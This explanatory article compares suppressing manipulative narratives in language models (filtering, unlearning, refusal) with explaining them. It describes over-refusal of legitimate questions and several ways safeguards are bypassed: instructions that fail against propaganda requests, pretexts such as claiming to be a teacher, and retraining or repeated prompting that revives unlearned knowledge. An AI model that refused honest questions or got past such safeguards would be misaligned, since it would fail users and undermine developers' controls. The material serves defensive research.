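# Training AI models to explain manipulative narratives or to forget them

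## What it means to suppress a narrative or to explain it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, including propaganda and conspiracy theories as well as articles that refute them. A trained model can therefore repeat a false story to someone who asks about it, or write a new version for someone who wants to spread it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists influence and manipulation among the malicious uses of AI, and notes that in experiments AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing.

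A developer can suppress a manipulative narrative, keeping it out of the model or out of its answers, by filtering the training data, making the finished model forget the narrative, or training the model to refuse. The alternative is contextualising, in which the model answers by explaining what the narrative claims, what the evidence shows and which techniques make it persuasive. Developers may favour suppression if they worry that a model's knowledge of the narrative will help people who would misuse it, and contextualising if they worry that a model without that knowledge will serve everyone else badly.

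### Narratives, techniques and honest persuasion

A narrative is a recurring story that links claims about the world into a message, such as "vaccines cause autism and officials are hiding it". Scholars have no single definition. *Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging*, a 2026 paper on finding narratives in chat messages, adopts Dennison's definition of narratives as "selective depictions of reality" that, unlike specific stories, apply to many situations. *From Repetition to Recognition* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) offers a more practical criterion, defining a narrative as a declarative sentence that a reader could agree or disagree with and that is general enough to cover many texts. For example, "Climate solutions won't work" is a narrative, while "climate" is only a topic.

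A narrative ties several claims together, so refuting one may leave the others intact. *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels* (2026) argues that narratives are strong because they resonate emotionally and fit people's identities, and that this makes them resistant to correction.

Narratives are also hard to list, which complicates suppression because a developer has to specify what to suppress. The eight datasets that Upravitelev and colleagues describe contain between 7 and 170 narratives each, and the lists need revision as new variants appear. In a small pilot, they asked two annotators to judge narratives that software had extracted from two of the datasets. Many of these narratives were each drawn from a single claim, yet the annotators recognised them as disinformation narratives, apparently from what they already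 knew. A filter based on repetition within one body of text would miss such cases.

A manipulation technique, unlike a narrative, is a way of persuading that works around a person's judgement, such as fearmongering, scapegoating or a false choice. The same technique can be used to promote any narrative. *ExTax* (2026), a system for detecting disinformation, records the roles people play in a narrative separately from the persuasion techniques, which it groups into six families that include attacks on reputation, simplification and distraction. Catalogues of techniques are short, and the same techniques appear in narratives about health, politics and war. This is the main reason to hope that a model that has learned to recognise techniques could handle a narrative it has not seen before.

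Manipulative techniques do not need false claims. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) points out that propaganda often cherry-picks facts, so a fact-checker may find nothing to correct. People can also make false claims without manipulating anyone, as when a worried father repeats a false claim about vaccines because he believes it.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion. Rational persuasion gives a person facts and reasons, and succeeds only if these withstand the person's scrutiny. Manipulation circumvents or weakens the person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes a similar distinction and adds that manipulation is often covert, so its target does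 not fully realise how or why their judgement is shifting.

The distinction is clear in principle but harder to apply to a given sentence. Akbulut and colleagues look for eight cues, including appeals to fear and false urgency. But a doctor who tells a parent that measles can kill is also appealing to fear, and the fear is warranted. Jose and colleagues had a similar difficulty with "doubt", the technique of questioning someone's credibility, which honest critics also do. Their software agreed so poorly with human experts about this technique that they dropped it from the analysis.

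Akbulut and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the attempt to bypass someone's reasoning, which they count as a wrong even when it fails. Outcome harm occurs if the person comes to believe or do something against their own interest. In their experiments with 10,101 participants, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how often people changed their minds. Counting the manipulative techniques in a text therefore measures process harm but is a weak guide to outcome harm.

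### Where each method acts

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting a large body of text. The model gets most of its knowledge at this stage. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of examples, which shapes how it answers and what it refuses. When the model is in use, its parameters stay fixed, but its input text varies. That text includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and any documents that a search tool fetches.

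| Stage | Suppression | Contextualising |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Filtering: leaving out texts that carry the narrative | Recontextualised data: harmful texts rewritten to explain their own risks or errors |
| Further training | Unlearning; training the model to refuse to write propaganda | Training the model to recognise techniques; model immunisation |
| Use | An instruction not to produce propaganda | A warning about manipulation, with or without a refuted example |

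Unlearning is further training meant to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. It uses a forget set, the texts whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the texts on which the model should perform as well as before. Researchers call it relearning when the lost knowledge comes back after a little more training.

Model immunisation is fine-tuning on false claims that are labelled as false and paired with corrections. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes the method and rewards the model for either giving the correction or refusing to engage, so in practice immunisation can train a model either to explain a narrative or to suppress it. The name comes from psychology, where inoculation means building a person's resistance to persuasion with a warning and a weakened, refuted example. Inoculation is the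 best-known form of prebunking, which covers any warning or refutation given before the misinformation. A warning with no example is called forewarning.

The stage at which a method is applied affects how long it lasts. An instruction at the time of use is the easiest of the three to add and perhaps the easiest to override. Jose and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a standing instruction to be factual and not to produce propaganda, then asked it for propaganda. Their detector classified 99% of the articles as propaganda, about the same rate as without the instruction.

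Filtering is at the other extreme. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls measures taken before training "uniquely durable" because nobody downstream can reactivate a capability that the model never had. It also acknowledges that a filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied at the time of use. That limitation may be tolerable for a chemical synthesis, because the user must first find the synthesis. But a narrative fits in one sentence, so anyone who wants the model to work with it can type it in.

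### One narrative and four requests

The claim that vaccines cause autism is a good test case because it is politically complicated but the evidence is unusually clear. A 1998 study in *The Lancet* did much to spread it. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, director-general of the World Health Organization, recalled at a briefing (WHO, 2025) that the study turned out to be fraudulent and that the idea persisted after its retraction. In November 2025, WHO's vaccine safety committee examined 31 studies from several countries, published between 2010 and August 2025, and found no causal link, according to UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025). The committee had reached the same conclusion in 2002, 2004 and 2012.

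However, an official US source now supports the narrative that vaccines cause autism, so a developer who filters training data by trusting government websites would let it in. On 19 November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its vaccine safety page to assert that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*. Until then, the CDC had told readers of the page that studies showed no link, according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*, reported that by August 2026 President Trump had ordered changes to childhood vaccination and publicly blamed vaccines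 for a rise in autism, while the health secretary's own research had not yet produced evidence of a link.

Imagine two models, one built to suppress this narrative and one built to contextualise it, and four people who write to them.

A historian asks what the story is and where it came from. The contextualising model can describe the 1998 study, the fraud, the retraction, the accusation that officials were hiding the truth, and how a health agency came to lend the story credibility. A suppressing model that has learned to refuse will not answer. If the developer used filtering or unlearning instead, the answer is likely to be vague or wrong. It may well lack the refutation too, because articles that debunk a claim have to state it, so a filter that searches for the claim will also remove them.

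Next, a parent asks whether it is true. Some suppressing models would answer correctly, because a developer can remove text that supports the narrative from the data and leave the medical reviews. But a model that refuses too readily may treat the question itself as misinformation. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that their own method risks this over-refusal, in which a model rejects legitimate questions that merely resemble false claims. They also describe a model that will not state that vaccines cause autism, yet hedges when someone asks about the relationship. The contextualising model answers no, mentions the 31 studies, and explains that the link can look real to a family because children receive several vaccines at about the age when parents often first notice signs of autism. It also has to explain why the CDC's page gives a different answer, or the parent will find that page and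 wonder what else the model left out.

The third person pastes in a post and asks what is wrong with it. The post describes a boy who stopped speaking a week after an injection, cites a university study that does not exist, promises a shocking truth, and includes a question about when the government will admit the cover-up. Raza and colleagues list all four moves among the linguistic patterns of misinformation: implying a cause from timing alone, fabricating a citation, replacing evidence with emotion, and building a false premise into a question. Filtering has not kept this narrative from the model, because the user has supplied it. A suppressing model may refuse, or may try to analyse a claim it has no information about. It might still spot the emotional wording and the loaded question, but it would struggle to tell that the citation is false, because that takes knowledge of the real research.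 The contextualising model can do both, though it should be careful with the mother's account of what happened and in what order, which may be sincere.

The last request comes from a propagandist who wants a new post written. Suppression is meant for requests like this, and the model should refuse. A contextualising model that only explained the narrative would be a poor safeguard, because the propagandist could use a list of what makes it persuasive as instructions. It therefore also needs to refuse this request while still answering the other three, but the boundary is easy to blur because the propagandist can claim to be a teacher who needs an example for class. Forgetting alone has a different weakness. Raza and colleagues argue that removing false statements from training data leaves the rhetorical templates in place. A propagandist can type in the claim and ask for a frightening story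 about it, and a model that was never trained on the claim can still write one.

### Four tests

The four requests suggest what to measure. One test is whether the model gives little help to misuse. A tester asks it for propaganda, directly and in disguise, counts how often it complies, judges how good the propaganda is, and compares the results with what a propagandist could do without the model. Raza and colleagues distinguish declining to endorse a false claim from declining to write persuasive text for it on request. A model can do the first without doing the second, for instance by saying that the earth is round and then writing a fluent case that it is flat.

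For cases like the pasted post, evaluators should test whether the model can tell manipulative texts from honest ones, preferably with narratives that its training did not cover. For cases like the historian's and the parent's, they should test how useful the model is to honest users, including how often it refuses them and whether its answers are accurate and complete.

Persistence is whether a model still behaves as its developer intended after someone has trained it further, which no single conversation can show. It matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists resistance to such tampering first among its unsolved problems.

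A common way to test persistence is to measure how much further training it takes to restore what the developer removed. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested this with medical knowledge by filtering medical text out of the training data and adding steps during pretraining that pushed the model away from predicting such text. At one billion parameters, a small size today, this model needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone before it could predict unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. Unlearning after pretraining gave less protection. The factor of 20 may not hold for a conspiracy theory, because a narrative is a short message and medical knowledge is a large body of detail.

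The same test applies to contextualising. Further training may remove a model's refusals but leave its knowledge of persuasion intact, which would make it a better tool for a propagandist than a model that never had that knowledge.

### Telling a better judge from a more suspicious one

A model can catch all the manipulation in the recognition test by calling every text manipulative, as can a person who trusts nothing. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, deals with this by separating discrimination (how well a judge tells manipulative texts from honest ones) from response bias (how readily the judge calls any text manipulative).

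Let H be the share of manipulative items that the judge flags and F the share of honest items that the judge flags. The theory assumes that each item gives the judge some impression of manipulativeness, and that these impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for honest items and one, further along, for manipulative items. The judge flags whatever lies above some cut-off. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.52 and z(30%) is about −0.52. Two formulas follow:

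d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The first, d′, measures discrimination as the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the judge is guessing. The second, c, measures response bias. It is zero when the cut-off lies midway between the curves and negative when the judge leans towards flagging.

Suppose a judge flags 70% of manipulative items and 30% of honest ones, and training changes these rates in one of two ways. The last two columns apply the rates to 1,000 posts, 100 of them manipulative.

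| Judge | H | F | d′ | c | Manipulative posts flagged | Honest posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 70 | 270 |
| More suspicious | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | −0.52 | 85 | 450 |
| Better at telling them apart | 85% | 30% | 1.56 | −0.26 | 85 | 270 |

If a study reported results only for the manipulative posts, both kinds of training would appear equally successful. In the middle row, however, d′ stays near 1.04. The judge has only become quicker to flag posts, and it wrongly flags 180 more honest ones. In the bottom row, d′ rises to about 1.56. The value of c also changes, although the judge flags no more honest posts than before. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) explain in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* that measures of bias can change when the curves move, as well as when the cut-off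 moves. A change in c therefore does not, on its own, show that a judge has changed standards.

Real judgements also show why the share of falsehoods people reject can mislead on its own. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025), 274 Americans judged 80 political headlines as true or false. On average they rejected 72% of the false headlines, but also 54% of the true ones. In a second study, 222 people in Britain and the United States judged statements about COVID-19 vaccines and rejected 76% of the false ones and 34% of the true ones. The two groups rejected similar shares of falsehoods, but applying the formula to the average shares gives a d′ of about 0.48 in the first study and 1.12 in the second.

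Readers who compare studies need to check which items count as the signal. Hubeny and colleagues ask how well people detect truth, so their H is the share of true items that people accept. Swapping signal and noise leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a positive c in their paper indicates a sceptic.

Excess suspicion is also harmful. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that failing to believe the truth can be worse than believing a falsehood. Someone who rejects sound evidence for COVID-19 vaccines may go unvaccinated, whereas the main risk from believing that 5G masts cause the disease is damage to the masts. A model with the same fault would warn the parent against the WHO's review as readily as against the pasted post. Measuring suspicion separately from the ability to tell true from false can also change the conclusion about whether a method works. Modirrousta-Galian and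 Higham reanalysed five studies of online games meant to inoculate players against fake news, and found that the games had made players more inclined to call any news false but no better at telling true from fake. However, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, a later reanalysis of 33 experiments by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, found better discrimination with no increase in bias.

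## How unlearning works and whether the narrative stays gone

Unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the narrative. The surest way to remove it would be to train a new model from scratch without the texts that contain it. That is too expensive for a large model, so developers look for a short round of further training that has nearly the same effect. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, trace the term to a 2015 paper and most of the early work to privacy laws that let people have their personal data deleted. Researchers have since tried unlearning on dangerous knowledge, copyrighted novels and false claims. These are harder to remove than one person's records because a model learns them from many texts.

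### Objectives and algorithms

Let π_θ(x) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to a text x. Ordinary training lowers the loss, −log π_θ(x), which makes the text more likely. Unlearning raises the loss on the forget set and holds it down on the retain set. Written as one quantity to minimise, the objective is

L(θ) = E_forget[log π_θ(x)] + λ · E_retain[−log π_θ(x)]

Here E is the average over a set, and λ sets the weight given to retention. The first term falls as the forget texts become less likely, and the second falls as the retain texts become more likely. Setting λ = 0 gives gradient ascent, the simplest method, while a positive λ gives gradient difference.

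In gradient ascent, the first term can always fall further because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of the forget texts long after the model has stopped producing them, which can damage its other abilities because they depend on the same parameters. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, used gradient ascent to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, fell from 57% to 25%, the level of random guessing. Adding a retain set of general facts raised the score only to 27%.

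Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. It compares the model's current probability for a forget text with the original model's probability, π_ref:

L_NPO = −(2/β) · E_forget[log σ(−β · log(π_θ(x)/π_ref(x)))]

The function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a positive setting. If r stands for the ratio π_θ(x)/π_ref(x), the loss on one text simplifies to (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), which cannot fall below zero. Differentiating it gives the same direction as gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

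w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r = 1 and w = 1, so the two methods take the same first step. With β = 1, a text that has become a hundred times less likely has a weight of about 0.02, and training almost stops lowering its probability. The model can still lose general ability despite this slowdown. In Pan and Wang's test, the MMLU score was 28% after NPO. The damage depends on how aggressively the developer trains as well as on the formula, and gentler runs by other researchers did far less damage.

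Gradient ascent and NPO both act on the model's output. Another family acts on its internal representations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) on the way to an answer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) picks a random direction u and trains the model to move the representation h(t) of every token t in a forget text towards it:

L_RMU = E_forget[Σ_t ‖h(t) − c·u‖²]

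The constant c sets how far along u the target lies, and a second term keeps the representations of retain texts where they were. The model's later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the forgotten topic comes up. RMU preserved the model's general knowledge in Pan and Wang's test, with an MMLU score of 55%.

A newer relative, MLP Breaking, has no random target. It takes the output h(t) of a feed-forward layer, a part of the network where much factual knowledge seems to sit, and turns it away from the original output h₀(t). Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, write it as

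L_MLP = E_forget[Σ_t ReLU(⟨h(t), h₀(t)⟩ / ‖h₀(t)‖²)]

The angle brackets measure how closely the two outputs match in direction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each token contributes 1 while its output is unchanged and 0 once its output is at right angles to the original, so this loss also has a lower bound.

### Writing a forget set for the vaccine narrative

All of these methods need a forget set. For "vaccines cause autism and officials are hiding it", a developer might start with a few thousand posts that assert the narrative. The trouble shows up in three sentences of the kind that any web-trained model has met:

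- Vaccines cause autism, and officials are hiding it.
- There is no good evidence that vaccines cause autism.
- The 1998 study persuaded many parents that vaccines cause autism.

Gradient ascent on the first sentence makes "autism" less likely after "vaccines cause". The fact-check and the history both depend on that same prediction. The developer can put them in the retain set, but then one term of the objective lowers the probability and the other raises it. The model can satisfy both only by learning to tell the contexts apart, so that it completes the phrase in a medical review and avoids it in an angry post. Training has then changed only the contexts in which the model produces the narrative, without removing it.

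Even careful sorting would leave this difficulty, because a model has to be able to state the claim to tell a parent what is wrong with it. Few honest users need a recipe for a pathogen, so a developer can reasonably aim to remove every trace of one. But a model with every trace of the vaccine narrative removed could not give the parent a good answer, so the most a developer can sensibly want is a model that no longer asserts the narrative. Likewise, if the CDC's revised page goes into the forget set, the model may be unable to explain to a parent what the page says and why scientists object to it.

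A forget set can also be a sample of several different behaviours. Triantafillou and colleagues separate two goals that are usually both called "unlearning". *Untraining* aims for the model that training without the forget set would have produced. *Unlearning*, in their stricter sense, aims for the model that training without any example of the behaviour would have produced, including examples nobody listed. A developer who perfectly untrained 5,000 posts claiming that vaccines cause autism would see almost no change, because the model would still have learned the narrative from the remaining posts and from articles that refute it. Only unlearning in the stricter sense would help against a narrative, but they point out that a partial forget set does not uniquely determine the behaviour to remove. The 5,000 posts are also examples of "vaccines can have side effects", which is true, of "officials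 conceal harm", which is sometimes true, and of parents describing a child's diagnosis.

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, measured how far a model that unlearns specific examples of a claim also forgets the claim itself. They extracted claims from scientific papers in the public training data of the language model OLMo and wrote several differently worded questions about each. They split the questions into two sets, had the model unlearn one, and tested it on both. If the model had forgotten a claim, its scores on both sets should fall.

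Unlearning with gradient difference mostly taught OLMo-3-7B to fail the particular questions it was trained to unlearn. For 127 medical claims, exact answers to those questions fell from 79% to 36%, while exact answers to other questions about the same claims fell only from 66% to 61%. For 141 claims from papers that journals had since retracted, the drops were from 88% to 45% on the unlearned questions and from 85% to 78% on the others.

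In one of their settings, the forgetting did spread. Applying NPO with a retain set to Llama-3-8B cut exact answers on the medical claims from 72% to 27% for the unlearned questions and from 56% to 15% for the others. But the MMLU score also fell, from 65% to 47%. A developer who checked only the retain sets would have missed this drop, because scores on both sets rose.

Unlearning is especially likely to worsen answers to honest questions that touch on the forgotten topic. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, give the example of someone asking a model that has unlearned bioweapons whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. Botulinum toxin belongs to both subjects. To measure the problem at scale, they joined a question about forgotten material to an unrelated one and compared the answer to the unrelated half with the original model's answer. After gradient ascent on Harry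 Potter trivia, the overlap between the two answers was 0.31 when the unrelated question was asked alone and 0.14 when it was joined to the other question. Overlap fell by a similar factor of two to three with other methods and on a dataset about famous people. Parents often ask mixed questions. If a model has unlearned the narrative that vaccines cause autism, a parent who asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism, and what to do about a fever afterwards, might get a poor answer to both.

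The vaccine narrative is also linked to many related topics, such as measles, *The Lancet*, the WHO and child development. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) gives the example of Albert Einstein, whose removal would affect a model's knowledge of physics, lists of Nobel laureates and the history of the Manhattan Project. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) tested how such connections affect forgetting in four models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, using questions about Harry Potter and the US senators of 2000–2010. Each question was scored by how closely the names in it were linked to others in the source texts. Before unlearning, the models recalled well-connected facts more often (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51).

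One unlearning method, which trains the model to give generic answers in place of specific ones, weakened the tendency of better-connected facts to survive, to between 0.16 and 0.33. Gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting on the retain set reversed that tendency, to between −0.14 and −0.25, so the best-connected facts became the least likely to survive. If this carries over to vaccines, the first method would leave the narrative relatively easy to retrieve, and the second would do the most harm to the central facts that a rebuttal uses.

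### A direct test on two political narratives

In *Between Suppression and Collapse*, Makovska and Fletcher (2026) avoided part of the sorting problem by building the forget set from the model's own answers. They chose two narratives: that NATO's expansion forced Russia into war against Ukraine, and that the United States is exploiting Taiwan and will abandon it. They asked four models of about 12 billion parameters to explain each narrative directly, in up to four languages. Of the 381 answers an annotator labelled, 257 gave the narrative as the main explanation, 90 included it among others and 34 rejected it. Only the first kind went into the forget sets, which contained no fact-checks or histories. The training lowered only the probability of the answer, not of the question.

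Their protocol, LENS, then tests the model with questions increasingly unlike the training examples. Questions at the first level ask for the narrative directly, those at the second attribute it to unnamed commentators, and those at the third ask for a comparison with a rival explanation. Those at the fourth replace the countries with letters. An answer counts as reproducing the narrative only if it lends the narrative credibility, so a model may describe it and call it misleading. Refusal counts as a failure. These rules set a standard close to what the parent and the historian need.

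A model can also stop repeating a narrative because it has stopped making sense, so Makovska and Fletcher combine the two outcomes in one score. Let B and A be the numbers of answers that reproduce the narrative before and after unlearning, and g the share of later answers that are broken, for example empty or repetitive. Relative suppression s is (B − A)/B, or zero if reproduction has increased, and

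SCE = s(1 − g)²

Suppose the model at first reproduced the narrative in 90 of 150 answers. A version that reproduces it in 30 answers and breaks down in 15 scores 0.67 × 0.9² = 0.54. Another that reproduces it in only 10 answers but breaks down in 75 scores 0.89 × 0.5² = 0.22.

The useful versions came from the middle of training. Early versions still reproduced the narratives, and late ones often suppressed them by producing degraded text. The selected versions reproduced the narratives less, and the effect could extend from direct questions to attributed and comparative ones. This is the best evidence that existing algorithms can act on a political narrative. However, the models kept the underlying associations and could still supply the real countries when given the version that replaced their names with letters. The evidence is also rough, because a single annotator labelled the forget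 data and the before-and-after counts rest on an automatic classifier whose labels Makovska and Fletcher call noisy. LENS varies the question without changing the model's parameters, so it does not test whether the narratives would return after more training.

Unlearning does not always remove misinformation. *OFFSIDE* (2025), a benchmark for removing misinformation from models that handle both images and text, scored how well a model reproduced the targeted content. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an Alibaba model, the score was 8.36 before unlearning, 8.49 after gradient ascent and 7.95 after NPO. Only one of the five methods reduced the score substantially, to 4.55.

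### Hidden or erased

If a model stops producing something, the information may have left its parameters or may only have become harder to reach. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) treats removal and output suppression as separate goals and argues that policymakers who expect one may get the other. Deeb and Roger (2024) made the difference measurable with an experiment in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*.

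They begin with a strict definition. Take a question such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, let Y be the correct answer, and let U(θ) be the parameters after unlearning. The information has gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the WHO had been founded in the other year, the unlearned parameters would look no different.

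Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with retraining. They take a collection of facts that do not give one another away, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearn all of them. Then they retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. Retraining cannot teach the held-out facts, so if the model can answer them again, it must have had them all along. Their measure is

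recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

On Llama 3 8B, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method Deeb and Roger tried, including gradient difference and RMU, as long as the model kept its general abilities. This held for event dates, exam questions and hazardous knowledge. The figure became a standard citation for the weakness of unlearning, and Xiao and colleagues cite it in 2026 as the reason for their own work. Stronger unlearning did not help much. Even when Deeb and Roger let RMU ruin the model's other knowledge, retraining brought back most of the dates.

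Deeb and Roger found an exception when they taught the model randomly generated birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning. For gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above what guessing would produce. Knowledge from a late, brief stage of training seems easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. TOFU, one of the most popular benchmarks, consists of facts about invented authors that researchers must first teach the model by fine-tuning, so results on TOFU may overstate how well a method removes knowledge from pretraining, such as the vaccine narrative.

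Later studies examined what unlearning changes inside a model. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each neuron, meaning each number in a hidden representation, raised or lowered the probability of the forgotten answer. Real erasure should weaken the neurons that raise that probability. They found that widely used methods instead mainly strengthened the neurons that lower it, leaving much of the original support for the answer in place. Further training can disturb these strengthened neurons, which the researchers call spurious unlearning neurons, and bring the answer back.

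Xiao and colleagues reach a compatible explanation through geometry. A model's representations vary mostly along a few main directions, which many texts share, with a long tail of minor ones. Existing methods make most of their changes along the main directions, and these are also the ones that later training restores fastest. In a simplified, linear analysis, the share of a change that retraining reverses along direction k is about

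1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction, T the number of retraining steps and c a positive constant. By the time retraining has undone 90% of a change along a main direction, it has undone only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

### What brings it back

Retraining can undo unlearning even when it doesn't involve the forgotten topic. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites an earlier study in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model that had undergone RMU, an unlearning method. That study also concluded that unlearning was about as fragile as ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse.

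Researchers disagree about which harmless texts best restore what a model was made to forget. Hu and colleagues made Llama-2-7B forget Harry Potter, then trained it on three kinds of text. When the unlearning method was NPO, overlap with the original answers rose from 0.28 to 0.49 after training on a general description of the character that did not contain the answers. It rose to 0.33 after training on text about wizards and magic, and barely rose after training on meaningless Latin filler. They concluded that closeness of topic matters.

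Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, objected that the three texts had received different amounts of training. When they gave each the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery, most of the advantage disappeared. In an experiment on TOFU, they made a model forget the names of some invented authors, then trained it either on other facts about those authors or on questions of the same form about different authors. The questions of the same form brought back more of the forgotten names under all three unlearning methods they tried. If sentence form is the main cause, a clinic that fine-tuned an unlearned model on ordinary questions about whether one thing causes another could accidentally revive the vaccine narrative. The finding also suggests paraphrasing the forget set into many forms before unlearning, which Yoon and colleagues tested with some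 success. A narrative already circulates in many wordings, so a varied forget set should be easy to collect.

Models can sometimes recover unlearned knowledge without further training. Pan and Wang gave unlearned models multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, then asked them to reconsider their answers. Without any hint, Llama-3-8B unlearned with gradient ascent improved from 25% correct to 41%, and the version unlearned with NPO improved from 25% to 48%. In another condition, they told the model when its first answer was wrong and had it choose another. A model with no knowledge would reach 50% across both attempts by guessing, but the gradient-ascent model reached 76% and the NPO model 70%. A parent who replies "are you sure?" is therefore testing whether the unlearning holds.

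RMU was much steadier. Its accuracy stayed at 27% when the model reconsidered and rose only to 54% in the condition where guessing gives 50%. Pan and Wang attribute this at least partly to rigidity. When told that an answer was wrong, the RMU model changed it only 18% of the time, whereas the original model almost always did. An exchange about hazardous biology also lowered the RMU model's MMLU score later in the conversation, from 55% to 23%. A model with the same fault on vaccines could discuss the narrative with a historian and then fail to answer the historian's questions on other topics. These tests used only multiple-choice questions and two models of seven and eight billion parameters, so the size of the effect in open conversation is uncertain.

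### Methods that resist relearning, and what they cost

The mechanisms above suggest repairs, several of which work better than anything available in 2024. Xiao and colleagues' minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the main directions from the representations before computing the unlearning loss, so that the loss acts on the minor ones. It works best together with MLP Breaking and CIR, an earlier technique that filters the training updates in a similar way. Yang and colleagues' method, SSIUU, instead penalises the growth of inhibiting neurons. The table gives percentage accuracy on the forgotten questions. Both teams retrained the models on part of the forget set and tested them on another part.

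| Study and model | What the model had to forget | Method | Original | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Hazardous cyber knowledge | RMU | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| | | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| | Hazardous biology | RMU | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| | | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.0 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| | Dates of events | RMU | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
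| | | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 68.4 | 25.9 | 30.9 |
| Yang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | Facts about celebrities | Gradient ascent | 91.9 | 0 | 68.4 |
| | | SSIUU | 91.9 | 0 | 14.8 |

In Xiao and colleagues' tests, accuracy with the combined method ends close to the 25% expected from guessing, and on the two hazardous subjects the method lowers the MMLU score by less than one point. This is a large improvement on the 88% recovery of 2024, and the knowledge came from pretraining, which makes it harder to remove. SSIUU is less consistent. On a Qwen model of similar size, accuracy recovered to 5% after retraining on a tenth of the forget set but to 29% after three tenths.

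A third approach deletes parameters. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, note that fine-tuning can change a parameter only if the new data activates it. They set to zero the parameters that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set, because retraining on harmless text will hardly change those. In a test on TOFU with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, they retrained an RMU model on a mixture of forget and retain texts, and the score for how much forgotten text could be extracted rose from 0.11 to 0.74. With their pruning, it rose only from 0.06 to 0.10, close to the 0.07 of a model never trained on the forget set.

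Pruning substantially reduced general usefulness. The benchmark score for usefulness was 0.38 after pruning, against 0.60 for a model that had never learned about the authors, and the MMLU score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model dropped from 79% to 67%. Chen and colleagues offer a setting that gives up some robustness to keep more usefulness. But the method depends on finding parameters that matter for the forget set and not for the retain set, and there may be few of these when the two sets are a narrative and its refutation.

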